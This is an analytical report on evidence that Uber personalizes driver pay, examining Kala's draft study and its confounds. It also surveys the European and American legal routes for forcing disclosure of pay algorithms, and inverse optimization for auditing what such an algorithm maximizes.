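Trip records can show that pay fell without showing why. Jyotsana Kala, a doctoral student in economics at the University of California, Irvine, has used them to test more directly for personalized pay. In the public abstract of an April 2026 seminar, Kala reports that Uber's switch to upfront pay cost more to drivers who accept nearly every offer than to drivers who refuse many. Kala describes this as consistent with Uber learning drivers' reservation wages (the lowest pay each will accept) from their acceptances and refusals. Uber has denied that acceptance rates or past trips affect its fares.

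The paper is a preliminary draft dated April 13, 2026, and Kala asks readers not to cite or circulate it. No later version seems to be public. Only the draft has numbers, and they may change. The direction of the pay results is the same as in an earlier abstract in UC Santa Barbara's *Macro Lunch Talks*, which did not yet mention passenger fares or waiting times. The data come from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which works with drivers' unions. *Jyotsana Kala*, a short biography on ProMarket, mentions a grant for the research from the International Center for Law & Economics.

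### Comparing states that switched with states that didn't

The data cover 1,909,272 trips by 647 Uber drivers in 46 states, from January 2021 to June 2025. The average trip was 7.7 miles long and paid the driver $16.22 before surge pay, bonuses and tips. By Kala's count, Uber introduced upfront pay in six of the states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, and kept the rate card in the other 15.

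The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in pay where Uber switched with the change where it didn't. Suppose comparable trips paid these amounts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that switched | $15.00 | $14.80 | −$0.20 |
| State that kept the rate card | $14.00 | $14.60 | +$0.60 |

The estimated effect of the switch is −$0.20 minus $0.60, or −$0.80 per trip. Drivers in the first state earned only 20 cents less per trip than before. The other 60 cents is a raise that the method assumes they would have received without the switch, because pay in the second state rose by that amount.

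Kala's data follow the same general pattern. Earnings in the states that switched fell at first and then leveled off, while earnings in the rate-card states kept rising. The estimates therefore depend heavily on whether earnings in the states that switched would otherwise have followed those in the rate-card states.

The full analysis also adjusts for each trip's distance, duration, surge status and type of service, and for the usual conditions in each pickup area at each hour. It gives every driver a separate baseline, so it compares each driver's pay with their own earlier pay. To look for personalization, Kala uses an interaction term to test whether the effect of the switch varies with the driver's rejection rate. The average driver refused 26% of offers, and 25 drivers refused none.

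### How much pay fell, and for whom

The main estimates are for pay per trip. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the switch | −$0.76 | $0.63 | −$1.99 to +$0.47 |
| Effect on a driver who refuses nothing | −$1.27 | $0.68 | −$2.60 to +$0.06 |
| Interaction: difference between refusing nothing and refusing everything | +$1.08 | $0.59 | −$0.08 to +$2.24 |

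All three intervals include zero, so none of the estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. Taken at face value, they mean that a driver with the average rejection rate lost 99 cents per trip (−$1.27 plus 26% of $1.08). Rejecting 10 percentage points fewer offers was associated with a further loss of 11 cents per trip, or about $14 a month for a driver who completes 130 trips.

Kala's draft puts the average pay cut at $1 in the introduction, $1.27 in the results and $2.41 in the conclusion. The $1.27 applies only to drivers who refuse nothing, and the $2.41 matches none of the printed estimates. One table also marks the interaction as significant at the 1% level, while a later table with the same numbers correctly marks it as significant only at the 10% level.

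The notes to those two tables also describe the standard errors differently, even though the standard errors are identical. According to one note, they allow for correlation among trips in the same state; according to the other, only among trips by the same driver. If the second note is right, the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the rollout affected many drivers in a state at once.

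Because the rollout was staggered, an ordinary regression partly compares states that switched in September with states that had already switched in March, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time. Kala therefore also uses a two-stage method. It predicts what each trip would have paid under the rate card, based only on trips that were paid that way, and then measures how far actual pay differed. The estimated average effect is −$0.69, but the paper doesn't print a standard error. The method can't show whether the loss varied with drivers' rejection rates, so it supports the finding that pay fell but not the explanation.

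The two-stage estimates also show pay rising slightly in the first year, though not significantly, and falling only later. The delay could be because Uber needed time to learn what pay drivers would accept, since their refusals revealed little about this when they could not see fares. But the same pattern would appear if Uber gradually cut everyone's offers.

Kala also finds evidence of personalization in how much pay differs between drivers. Before the switch, pay for comparable trips differed between drivers by similar amounts in both groups of states. Afterward, these differences grew in the states that switched and stayed about the same in the others. Over the whole sample, lasting differences between drivers account for only about 2% of the variation in pay. The driver characteristics in the data, including the rejection rate, explain about 3% of those lasting differences.

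### When drivers choose their trips

The records contain only the trips drivers completed, not the offers they refused. This matters because when Uber began setting upfront pay by algorithm, it also let most drivers see the fare before accepting, which they couldn't do before. A gap in average pay between choosier drivers and others could therefore have appeared with the switch, even if they all received identical offers.

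Suppose Ana and Ben both earn $12 for a certain kind of trip under the rate card. After the switch, both get identical offers for such trips, spread evenly from $8 to $16. Ben accepts them all and averages $12. Ana rejects the half that pay less than $12 and averages $14 on the rest. Someone analyzing their completed trips would find that the switch favored the driver who refuses more, and that the gap in their average pay per trip grew from zero to $2.

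In this example, each 10-point increase in the refusal rate raises average pay by 40 cents, nearly four times the 11 cents in Kala's data. Offers would need to vary much less to produce the actual estimates. Suppose Uber cuts every driver's offers by an average of $1.27, and offers for comparable trips are spread evenly over a range of $2.16. A driver who accepts everything loses an average of $1.27 per trip, while one who refuses the lowest 26% of offers loses 99 cents. Both figures match Kala's estimates, even though pay isn't personalized. Real drivers also refuse trips for reasons other than pay, such as the destination, so the range would have to be somewhat wider.

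The passenger fares suggest that drivers chose in this way. After the switch, each extra 10 points in a driver's rejection rate was associated with a fare about 41 cents higher for a comparable trip, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Kala takes this as further evidence of personalized pay, arguing that Uber charges passengers more when they get a choosy driver so that it can pay that driver more. But Uber quotes the passenger a price before it knows which driver will accept, so it can't base the price on that driver, though it could charge more in areas where most drivers are choosy.

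A simpler explanation is that choosy drivers pick trips with higher fares. Kala adjusts for how busy a pickup area usually is at each hour, but not for unusually busy evenings, when both fares and offers may be high. If drivers received just 26 cents of each extra dollar of fare, their choices would account for the whole 11-cent difference in pay.

None of this shows that Uber ignores acceptance histories. Uber could be offering Ben less while Ana also picks the best of her offers, and the completed trips would reflect both. The rejection rate is also a poor way to detect effective personalization. If Uber offered every driver exactly their reservation wage, everyone would accept, and Ana's rejection rate would be as low as Ben's.

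### Kala's own checks

As one of several checks, Kala analyzes the two groups of trips separately. Among the treated trips, drivers whose refusal rate was 10 percentage points higher earned 25 cents more per trip, a statistically significant difference. The comparison group showed no clear relationship, so it is unlikely that choosy drivers simply earn more everywhere. But the check can't show whether the difference comes from personalized pay or from drivers' choice of trips, because drivers in the comparison group generally could not see fares in advance and so could not refuse the low ones.

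Another concern is that upfront pay itself may have changed how often drivers refuse offers. The data contain only one rejection rate per driver, based on the last three months of driving. A driver who refused 40% of offers in spring 2025 is therefore recorded as refusing 40% in 2021, even if she accepted nearly all of them then.

To get around this, Kala uses each driver's rating, experience, average wait and whether they also work for Lyft to estimate what their rejection rate would have been without upfront pay. With these estimated rates, the interaction is 6.63 with a standard error of 3.97. This is six times as large as the original, although Kala describes it as weaker, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Upfront pay could also have changed some of the inputs, such as the average wait. The check therefore does little to show how selective drivers were before the switch.

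Kala also compares rejection rates in markets that later switched with those in markets that never did, and finds no meaningful difference before the change. The comparison is meant to rule out that Uber chose markets where drivers were already less selective. Without rejection rates from before the switch, such a comparison must rely on recent ones, which can't show how selective drivers were when Uber made its choice.

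The last check uses New York City's public records of all Uber trips in April 2022. The records don't identify drivers, so Kala assumes that a passenger's long wait means the driver who accepted was willing to work for low pay. For trips of the same distance and duration, longer waits went with lower driver pay. Personalized pay might produce this pattern, but so would several drivers refusing a trip because it paid badly. New York also sets minimum driver pay by formula, so its pay data are a weak test of Uber's own algorithm.

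### What else changed

When Uber introduced upfront pay, it also raised pay for short trips and cut it for long ones, which The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Upfront Pricing Makes a Move Into New Markets* (2022) calls "rate rebalancing". Kala's main analysis, however, applies the same rates to every trip, 97 cents for an extra mile and 49 cents for an extra minute. When the two groups are analyzed separately, an extra mile added $1.10 and an extra minute 53 cents in the comparison group, compared with 55 cents and 24 cents in the treated group.

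At the main analysis's rates, a trip of 20 miles and 30 minutes pays $24.35 more than one of 5 miles and 10 minutes, but at the treated group's own rates it pays only $13.05 more. A driver who does many long trips will therefore look underpaid after the switch, even if everyone is paid by the same rules. If drivers who accept everything do more long trips, this alone could make them seem to lose more. The separate analyses reduce the problem by giving each group its own rates. The link between refusals and pay still appears in them, so rebalancing is probably not the whole explanation.

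The rollout dates are uncertain too. Uber gave Kala no official dates, so the study relies on when drivers remember first seeing the new system, and the main analysis assigns one date to each state. But Uber launched city by city. Tampa was in the first wave in March 2022, while The Rideshare Guy lists Miami and Orlando in a later one, so a single date for Florida would put some trips in the wrong group. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) says the system began in some cities in 2021 and was to reach more in 2025, so some drivers in the "never switched" states may have switched before the data end. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

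The choice of comparison states could push the estimate the other way. Three-quarters of the trips come from Washington, Colorado, California, Florida and Oregon. The Rideshare Guy's 2022 lists include cities in California, Colorado and Florida but none in Washington or Oregon, so those two states may supply many of the comparison trips. If Seattle's legal minimum for trip pay rose during those years, the raise for Seattle drivers would look like a pay cut caused by Uber's algorithm elsewhere. This could explain much of the average effect, though not why the effect varied with rejection rates. Kala could test this explanation by leaving out the Washington trips.

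Researchers with company data can avoid some of these problems. Li and colleagues studied Lyft's 2024 guarantee using Lyft's own trip records and known rollout dates. They found that drivers worked longer, earned more per trip and completed more trips per hour. Even so, their estimates of the increase in weekly hours ranged from 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method.

The drivers in Kala's sample are also unusual because they volunteered their records and had joined Uber, on average, more than six years earlier. Drivers who quit when their pay fell are less likely to have taken part, so the estimated loss could be too small. The sample also provides little evidence about newcomers, whom many drivers believe Uber treats better at first.

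### Lower fares and shorter waits

According to the seminar abstract, upfront pay made the market more efficient by reducing passenger fares and drivers' waits between trips. Kala estimates that fares fell by $2.60 a trip (standard error $1.19) and waits by 1.59 minutes (standard error 0.70). Kala attributes both changes to the choosier drivers that personalized pay can attract.

If the estimates are right, drivers may have lost nothing per hour compared with drivers in the rate-card states. The average trip took 16.2 minutes and followed a wait of 17.4 minutes, so $16.22 per trip works out to $28.94 an hour. Taking 76 cents off the pay and 1.59 minutes off the wait gives $28.95. In Britain, Binns and colleagues found that waits got longer after the switch, which accounted for most of the fall in hourly pay.

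The shorter waits that Khosrowshahi reported from the pilot cities could have occurred without personalized pay. Showing drivers the destination could have shortened waits, because drivers who know where a trip goes may be less likely to accept it and then cancel. Trip Radar, which shows several drivers the same trip, expanded at about the same time and could also have shortened the gaps between trips.

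The fall in fares is harder to reconcile with other evidence, because *Uber revamps driver pay algorithm in large US pilot to attract drivers* reports Uber's statement that the 2022 pilot did not affect consumer fares. If Uber is right, the $2.60 may come from another difference between the states, such as a pay law that raised fares in the comparison group. That difference could also distort the estimate for driver pay. The pilot might still have lowered fares indirectly, by attracting more drivers.

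The estimates also imply that Uber's margin shrank. If passengers saved $2.60 a trip and drivers lost 76 cents, then $1.84 less remained for Uber, insurance and taxes. This would make sense if Uber accepted less per trip to complete more trips, but it is surprising if the algorithm's purpose was to keep more of each fare. *FairFare* also shows Uber's share falling in Colorado after 2022, but its data come from the same Observatory, so the two findings are not independent.

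Len Sherman, the Columbia professor who analyzed drivers' trip logs, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using Gridwise, YipitData and other sources, he found that Uber's take rate had reached 40% by the third quarter of 2023 and that its drivers' average monthly income fell by 17% that year, San Francisco Public Press reported. He also argues that Uber raised passengers' prices. In Britain, Uber kept more money per hour of driving while drivers' real hourly pay barely changed, so passengers were paying more.

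These findings can all be true because they measure different things. Suppose fares rise by $5.00 in the states that keep the rate card and by $2.40 in the states that switch to upfront pay. Kala's method would give an estimate that upfront pay lowered fares by $2.60, even though passengers in both groups of states are paying more. Sherman and the British researchers have no comparison group, so their figures also include everything else that changed over time. Kala's design can remove influences that affect all states equally, but only if the comparison states are suitable, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are suitable for fares.

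### What records would settle it

Uber's log of every offer, including those that drivers refused, would show whether drivers' average pay differs because they accept different trips or because Uber offers them different pay for the same trips. In the example, Ana averages $14 on completed trips and Ben averages $12, but the log would show that Uber offered both an average of $12. If Uber had offered Ana more than Ben for the same trips, her choice of which trips to accept could not explain the difference.

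The log would need to record each driver's acceptance history just before the offer, the distance to the pickup, how many drivers had already refused the trip, and whether the driver was in a pricing experiment. Without the distance and the number of refusals, an analyst could conclude that the platform offered a driver more for refusing past trips, when the reason was a distant pickup or another driver's refusal of the same trip.

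Even then, a link between refusals and offers might have another cause. Drivers who refuse a lot may work different hours, and Uber's software might be responding to those. Random pricing experiments would help separate the two explanations. If Uber had randomly offered Ben unusually good trips for a month, he would have accepted more of them without his reservation wage changing. If his offers later fell compared with those of similar drivers outside the experiment, that would suggest the software had responded to his acceptances.

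Drivers could collect part of this data themselves. Offers disappear too quickly to save by hand while working, but *FairFare* describes apps such as Mystro and Maxymo that help drivers calculate rates and filter trips. To filter trips, an app has to read each offer before the driver accepts it, so it could also save the offers the driver refuses. FairFare could save each driver's rejection rate at every daily update instead of keeping only the latest figure. Researchers would then know what each driver had accepted before an offer arrived, though only for drivers who volunteered, and they still wouldn't see what Uber offered everyone else.

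## What courts, regulators and disclosure laws have brought out

Courts and regulators can order a company to hand over records that drivers cannot collect themselves. European data protection law has given drivers their own trip records, and some American states require platforms to show drivers what each passenger paid. In 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to explain its pay system to a few drivers. But no court or regulator seems to have published an account of how that system works, or ruled on whether it learns the lowest pay each driver will accept.

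### Asking for one's own data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and Britain kept most of it after leaving the EU. Article 15 of the GDPR is the basis for the subject access requests that produced the British trip records.

How much drivers learn from requesting their data depends on how fully the company answers. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, asked for all his data because he couldn't understand why other drivers earned more. According to Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, he says Uber refused each request or met only part of it. The British drivers' files had gaps too, including about a year of missing passenger fares.

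The record of a refused offer is arguably personal data too, because it shows what the app offered a driver and how the driver responded. If Uber still has the record, the driver could ask for it. A complete answer would still cover only that driver. Ben could learn that Uber offered him £9 for a trip he refused, but he would need Ana's data to find out what it offered her for the same trip.

### The Amsterdam rulings of 2023

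Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. That article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents.

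Drivers backed by Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union used these articles to sue Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hail company with drivers in Britain. They filed in Amsterdam, where both companies had subsidiaries. In March 2021, the district court rejected most of the requests to Uber, including one about upfront pricing, according to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in three linked rulings on April 4, 2023. In one case, six British drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers and calculated upfront prices. In another, Ola drivers asked about fraud scores, how the company allocated journeys, and an "earning profile" it kept on them. The third case concerned three drivers in Britain and one in Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud.

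The court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it found that Article 22 did cover assigning rides and calculating prices. It could have ruled otherwise, because whether pay-setting affects drivers significantly depends on whether a judge looks at one offer or at the whole system. A driver will hardly notice getting 50p less for one trip, but loses £65 a month if it happens on 130 trips.

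The narrow reading also gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Uber argued in the dismissal case that its staff had reviewed the software's decisions, but the court found these reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The quotation comes from Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticizes the limit because software can shape a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation in such a case in 2020.

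### What Uber had to explain

According to Metikoš, the court required information about the factors behind a decision and their weights "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber also had to provide drivers' data in a form that software can read. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court did not consider PDF files good enough.

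Both companies objected that an explanation would expose trade secrets. The court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* summarizes the ruling more strongly, as a bar on using trade secrets to withhold relevant information. In Metikoš's account, the companies have more room to decide what to leave out.

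A list of factors and weights would show whether acceptance history is an input, which is the main thing Uber denies. It could still mislead readers about how much the input matters. Suppose the software offers five of every 100 drivers £4 less than the rest for a £10 trip, because those five rarely refuse a trip. Averaged over all 100 drivers, the adjustment is 20p, or 2% of the price. A list that gave acceptance history a weight of 2% would be accurate, but most readers would conclude that it hardly mattered.

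No such list seems to have become public. The order required Uber to inform only the drivers who had sued. Uber told TaxiPoint that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whose accounts it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. If so, even a full explanation might have described an older system than the one London drivers have worked under since January 2023.

Uber's response is better documented in the dismissal case. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two of the drivers and owed them €584,000, with another €4,000 accruing each day. Uber had supplied more detail about its human reviews but nothing meaningful about the automated part, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union ADCU. The judge wrote that Uber might be holding back because it did not want to "give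 an insight into its business and revenue model". Uber was still arguing that the decisions had not been automated. The ruling shows that drivers can win the right to an explanation and still not get one, although this dispute was about dismissals, not pay.

### An explanation that would answer the question

The EU's highest court went into more detail in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court decided that this did not explain her score, and the Viennese court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the EU court what explanation would be sufficient.

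According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

An explanation of what would have changed an offer would be much more useful to a driver than a list of weights. Suppose Uber offered Ben £9 for a trip after he had accepted 95 of his last 100 offers. Uber could tell him what it would have offered if he had accepted only 50. If the answer is £10, his higher acceptance rate cost him £1, and if it is £9, the rate made no difference to that offer. One such answer wouldn't settle how Uber treats other drivers, but a few hundred truthful ones would be strong evidence.

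However, Ben would not be able to check the answer. To make such checks possible, an expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that the credit firm give the woman its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The equivalent for a driver would be an anonymized list of offers made by the same software, which is close to an offer log. The Court of Justice put more emphasis on making the explanation understandable, and held that just handing over an algorithm is not enough. An explanation simple enough for Ben might leave out details an auditor would need to test it.

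The court required companies that claim trade secrecy to show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically give trade secrets priority. A judge could therefore examine Uber's pay software and conclude that drivers should see only part of the explanation.

An earlier ruling, known as SCHUFA, may also help drivers. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to do business with someone. Drivers could argue that the same applies to a prediction of how likely they are to accept an offer, if the software relies heavily on it to set their pay. Their argument is less certain because SCHUFA involved two separate companies, while Uber would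 be using its own prediction.

### The fine of nearly €825 million

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. This is the largest penalty so far over Uber's treatment of drivers, but it was not for how the company sets pay. The authority's investigation began with Ben Ali's campaign and a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

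The authority found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud and blocked others, temporarily or permanently, over low customer ratings. It found no human involvement in these decisions, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds that Uber broke Article 22 and failed to properly tell drivers that the decisions were automated. The fine was 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover.

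Uber said it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber told Reuters suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 in Europe it deactivated over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one year and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it doesn't show how many drivers the decision concerns. Uber also says it ended the practices years ago.

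The decision doesn't establish whether automated pay offers break the same rule. Losing an account immediately ends a driver's income from Uber, which is a much clearer effect than a slightly lower offer.

Still, a regulator could find out a great deal about pay, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and other information it needs from a company. The Dutch authority could use this power to demand the inputs to the pay software and the offers that drivers refused. Its staff must keep confidential information secret, so the public might learn only the conclusion. An investigation could also take a long time. Six years passed between the French complaint and the fine, and if an investigation into pay took as long, Uber might replace the software several times before it ended.

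### The collective action over pay

Worker Info Exchange International filed its case against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on September 2, 2026, and Booth (2026) reported the launch that day in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The case covers anyone who has completed at least one Uber trip in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania since December 1, 2020, according to the official extract of the writ, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*.

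The group's main claim is that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay and chooses who gets a trip without meaningful human involvement. It also claims that Uber had no legal basis for training its software on drivers' personal data and did not tell them enough about it. A separate claim concerns Uber's transfers of drivers' data to the United States between August 2021 and November 2023, for which the Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024.

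WIE International describes the pay system as a deeply intrusive form of profiling. It says drivers can't tell how their behavior affects their pay or the trips they get. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations.

The drivers could win without proving that Uber tracks anyone's reservation wage. If the court finds that software alone sets pay, that this significantly affects drivers and that no exception applies, Uber could be breaking Article 22 even if it would offer Ana and Ben the same amount for every trip. Uber could also win while personalizing pay, for example if it persuades the court that automated pay-setting is necessary for its contracts with drivers. The judgment alone may therefore not show what the software optimizes, and the evidence that emerges during the case could be more informative.

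A court can make findings about how software responds to workers' past behavior. In 2020, a court in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalized couriers who had missed work, even because of illness or a strike, by reducing their access to shifts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites the ruling as an example of how algorithms can punish collective action. However, the ruling concerned access to shifts rather than pay, and a worker can notice a lost shift more easily than a small cut in a pay offer.

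The group says on its website that the case asks the court to make Uber show how it calculates pay. The extract of the writ does not list this as a separate demand, but it asks the court to stop Uber from using drivers' data without properly informing them. To comply, Uber would presumably have to give drivers a fuller explanation.

WIE International also wants Uber to destroy the personal data it has processed for its pay and allocation models. Destroying the data could protect drivers from further profiling, but it could also eliminate the best evidence of whether past refusals affected their offers. The court could avoid this by having an independent expert keep a secure copy until the case is over.

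The claim for lost earnings rests on Oxera's preliminary estimates, which the extract presents more cautiously than the headlines did. According to the extract, hourly earnings fell for 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data, so the average loss does not apply to the rest.

The case is at an early stage, and no ruling seems to be public. Under Dutch procedure, other organizations can first file competing claims, and the court decides whether the group may represent the drivers before it considers the merits. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers, told Reuters it was preparing its own class action.

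### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with platform pay more directly. It covers software that makes or supports decisions about earnings, including the price of an individual job. It still applies when a person approves what the software recommends.

Platforms must tell workers which types of data and main parameters the software uses, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's personal data or behavior influences decisions. If a platform lowered a worker's offers because the worker kept accepting them, it would have to disclose that acceptances influenced the offers. Workers get a short explanation and can request a detailed one. Their representatives get the detailed version, as do authorities that request it.

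The directive also prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This might not stop a platform from estimating the lowest pay a worker will accept, since it could do so from accepted and refused offers without inferring anything about the worker's mood. A court would have to decide whether a prediction that a worker will take almost any job because he needs the money counts as information about his psychological state.

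At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a person may decide to suspend or close an account. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) also lists the right to have a person review significant decisions. These rules do not require a person to approve each offer before the driver sees it.

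Workers' representatives may choose an expert to help them examine the software when the platform consults them about it. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. This could be the most useful provision for an audit, because someone who understands pricing models could ask about training data and experiments that drivers may not know exist. But the directive doesn't explicitly give the expert access to the code or the offer log.

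The right to an expert also depends on workers' legal status, because it belongs to representatives of people with an employment relationship. A union of self-employed drivers may not qualify. The directive makes self-employed status easier to challenge by presuming that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Drivers may still have to win a dispute about employment before their representatives can bring in an expert on pay.

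Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia. They also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

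None of the six EU countries in the collective action against Uber met the deadline to implement the directive. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska (2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws. The EU can take late governments to court, and in 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for delaying a whistleblower protection law. The directive is too new to have revealed much about pay, and its value to auditors will depend on how much detail the first companies provide.

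### What American drivers and cities can see

American disclosure laws mostly cover how the customer's payment is divided. In 2024, Colorado and Minnesota both passed laws requiring receipts that itemize what the passenger paid and what the driver was paid.

These receipts let drivers calculate a take rate without asking the passenger. The laws also apply to Lyft, whose passenger prices were missing from the records FairFare collected. Colorado drivers could now pool receipts from both companies.

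The receipts arrive too late to help a driver decide whether to accept a trip, and they cover only completed trips. They don't show how the company calculated the driver's pay or whether it would have offered another driver more. Pooling them would produce a larger version of the existing trip records, with the same problem that drivers choose which offers to accept.

New York City publishes records of every Uber and Lyft trip, so audits there don't have to rely on volunteers for this data. Each record includes the request time, pickup and drop-off zones, distance, duration, passenger's fare and driver's pay. Anyone can use them to calculate how the companies' share changes with the fare, or how much pay varies among trips of the same length in the same area.

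The public records don't identify drivers, so nobody can use them to follow a driver from one trip to the next. They also leave out refused offers. Publishing driver identities would create a serious privacy problem, because a list of someone's trips can reveal where they live and when they are away. A city could instead collect identities and refused offers confidentially, test whether past refusals affect pay, and publish only the results.

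The DoorDash settlements added little to what was known about pay formulas, since the company had already published its tip rule.

### Questions from Congress

In March 2026, the House Oversight Committee wrote to several companies, including Uber and Lyft, to ask whether they used artificial intelligence and consumer data to tailor prices to individual customers. On July 14, Senator Mike Lee, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Antitrust (2026), sent Uber and Lyft a longer list of questions that covered drivers as well as customers.

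Lee asked each company to explain how it calculates a driver's pay for a trip and to list every category of data it uses. He also asked whether the company now calculates fares and driver pay independently and, if so, when that began, who approved it and why. An internal memo giving the reasons would be some of the best evidence yet of the business goal behind upfront pay.

Lee's questions about personalization are less thorough for drivers than for riders. He asked whether a rider's fare can depend on the fares that rider has accepted or rejected, and whether the companies experiment to estimate how much riders will pay. He did not ask the matching questions about drivers, although he raises the possibility in his letter that pay reflects "individualized predictions about their willingness to accept lower pay". A list of the data used for driver pay would still show whether acceptance history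 is included, provided the list is complete and doesn't rely on vague categories such as "marketplace data".

Lee requested the answers and supporting documents by August 14, including internal analyses, models and any tests for discriminatory effects. This may have been the broadest request yet for information about the two companies' pay software. But unlike a subpoena, a letter does not compel an answer, and neither company seems to have published its reply.

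None of these routes explicitly requires a platform to state what its pay software maximizes. The table shows what each route can reveal, which is often more than it has revealed so far.

| Route | Own trips | All trips | Refused offers | Inputs | Model logic | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR access request | Yes | No | Arguably, for one driver | That driver's personal data | No | No |
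| GDPR right to an explanation | No | No | No | Personal data used in the decision | In part | Only if needed to explain the decision |
| Data protection regulator | Yes | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence | Possibly, from internal documents |
| Dutch collective action | Yes, from access requests | If the court orders it | If the court orders it | If the court orders it | If the court orders it | Possibly, from internal documents |
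| Platform Work Directive | No new records of past trips | No | No | Main parameters | Relative importance of the parameters | No |
| Colorado and Minnesota receipts | Yes, with the passenger's payment | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York City trip data | No, because drivers are anonymous | Yes | No | Trip details only | No | No |
| Senate letter | No | No | No | Requested | Requested | Possibly, from internal documents |

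## How to specify a pay algorithm's objective and verify it

Even an auditor with Uber's full offer log, including refused offers and the inputs behind each one, might not be able to tell what the pay software maximizes, because several goals can produce the same offers. In the earlier example of a $20 fare and drivers whose reservation wages are spread evenly from $5 to $15, a platform that wants the largest average margin per request offers everyone $12.50. It would make the same offer if it wanted drivers to accept 75% of its offers at the lowest cost, or if it wanted to complete as many trips as possible while earning an average of at least $5.625 per request.

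All three goals are consistent with a $12.50 offer, so collecting more of these offers won't help the auditor distinguish them. The goals lead to different offers only when conditions change. If the fare rises to $22 and the drivers stay the same, a platform seeking the largest margin raises its offer to $13.50. A platform seeking 75% acceptance stays at $12.50, and one seeking the most trips raises its offer to $15, which every driver accepts. In statistical terms, data identify a goal only if no other candidate goal would have produced the same data.

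### Working backward from offers to a goal

Inverse optimization is the formal way to find a system's implied objective. Ordinary optimization finds the best decision for a given goal. Inverse optimization works backward from the system's decisions, looking for goals that would make them the best ones available.

Suppose the platform values a completed trip at v dollars on top of its margin, perhaps because a satisfied customer will come back. With P for the fare, w for the offer and F(w) for the share of drivers who accept, the platform maximizes

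(P + v − w) × F(w).

At the best offer, a small change in w makes no difference to this total, which gives

v = w + F(w)/f(w) − P,

where f(w) is the rate at which acceptances rise with pay. In the example, F(w)/f(w) is w − 5, so v is 2w − 5 − P. An offer of $12.50 on a $20 fare implies that v is zero, and an offer of $14 implies that the platform puts an extra $3 on completing the trip.

The calculation needs facts that outsiders rarely have. If every trip costs the platform $3 in insurance and the auditor doesn't know it, a $12.50 offer means that the platform values completion at $3, but the formula finds only the value minus the cost. A wrong guess about drivers' reservation wages also distorts the estimate. If those wages start at $8 instead of $5, the same offer gives a v of −$3, which would imply that the platform prefers not to complete trips.

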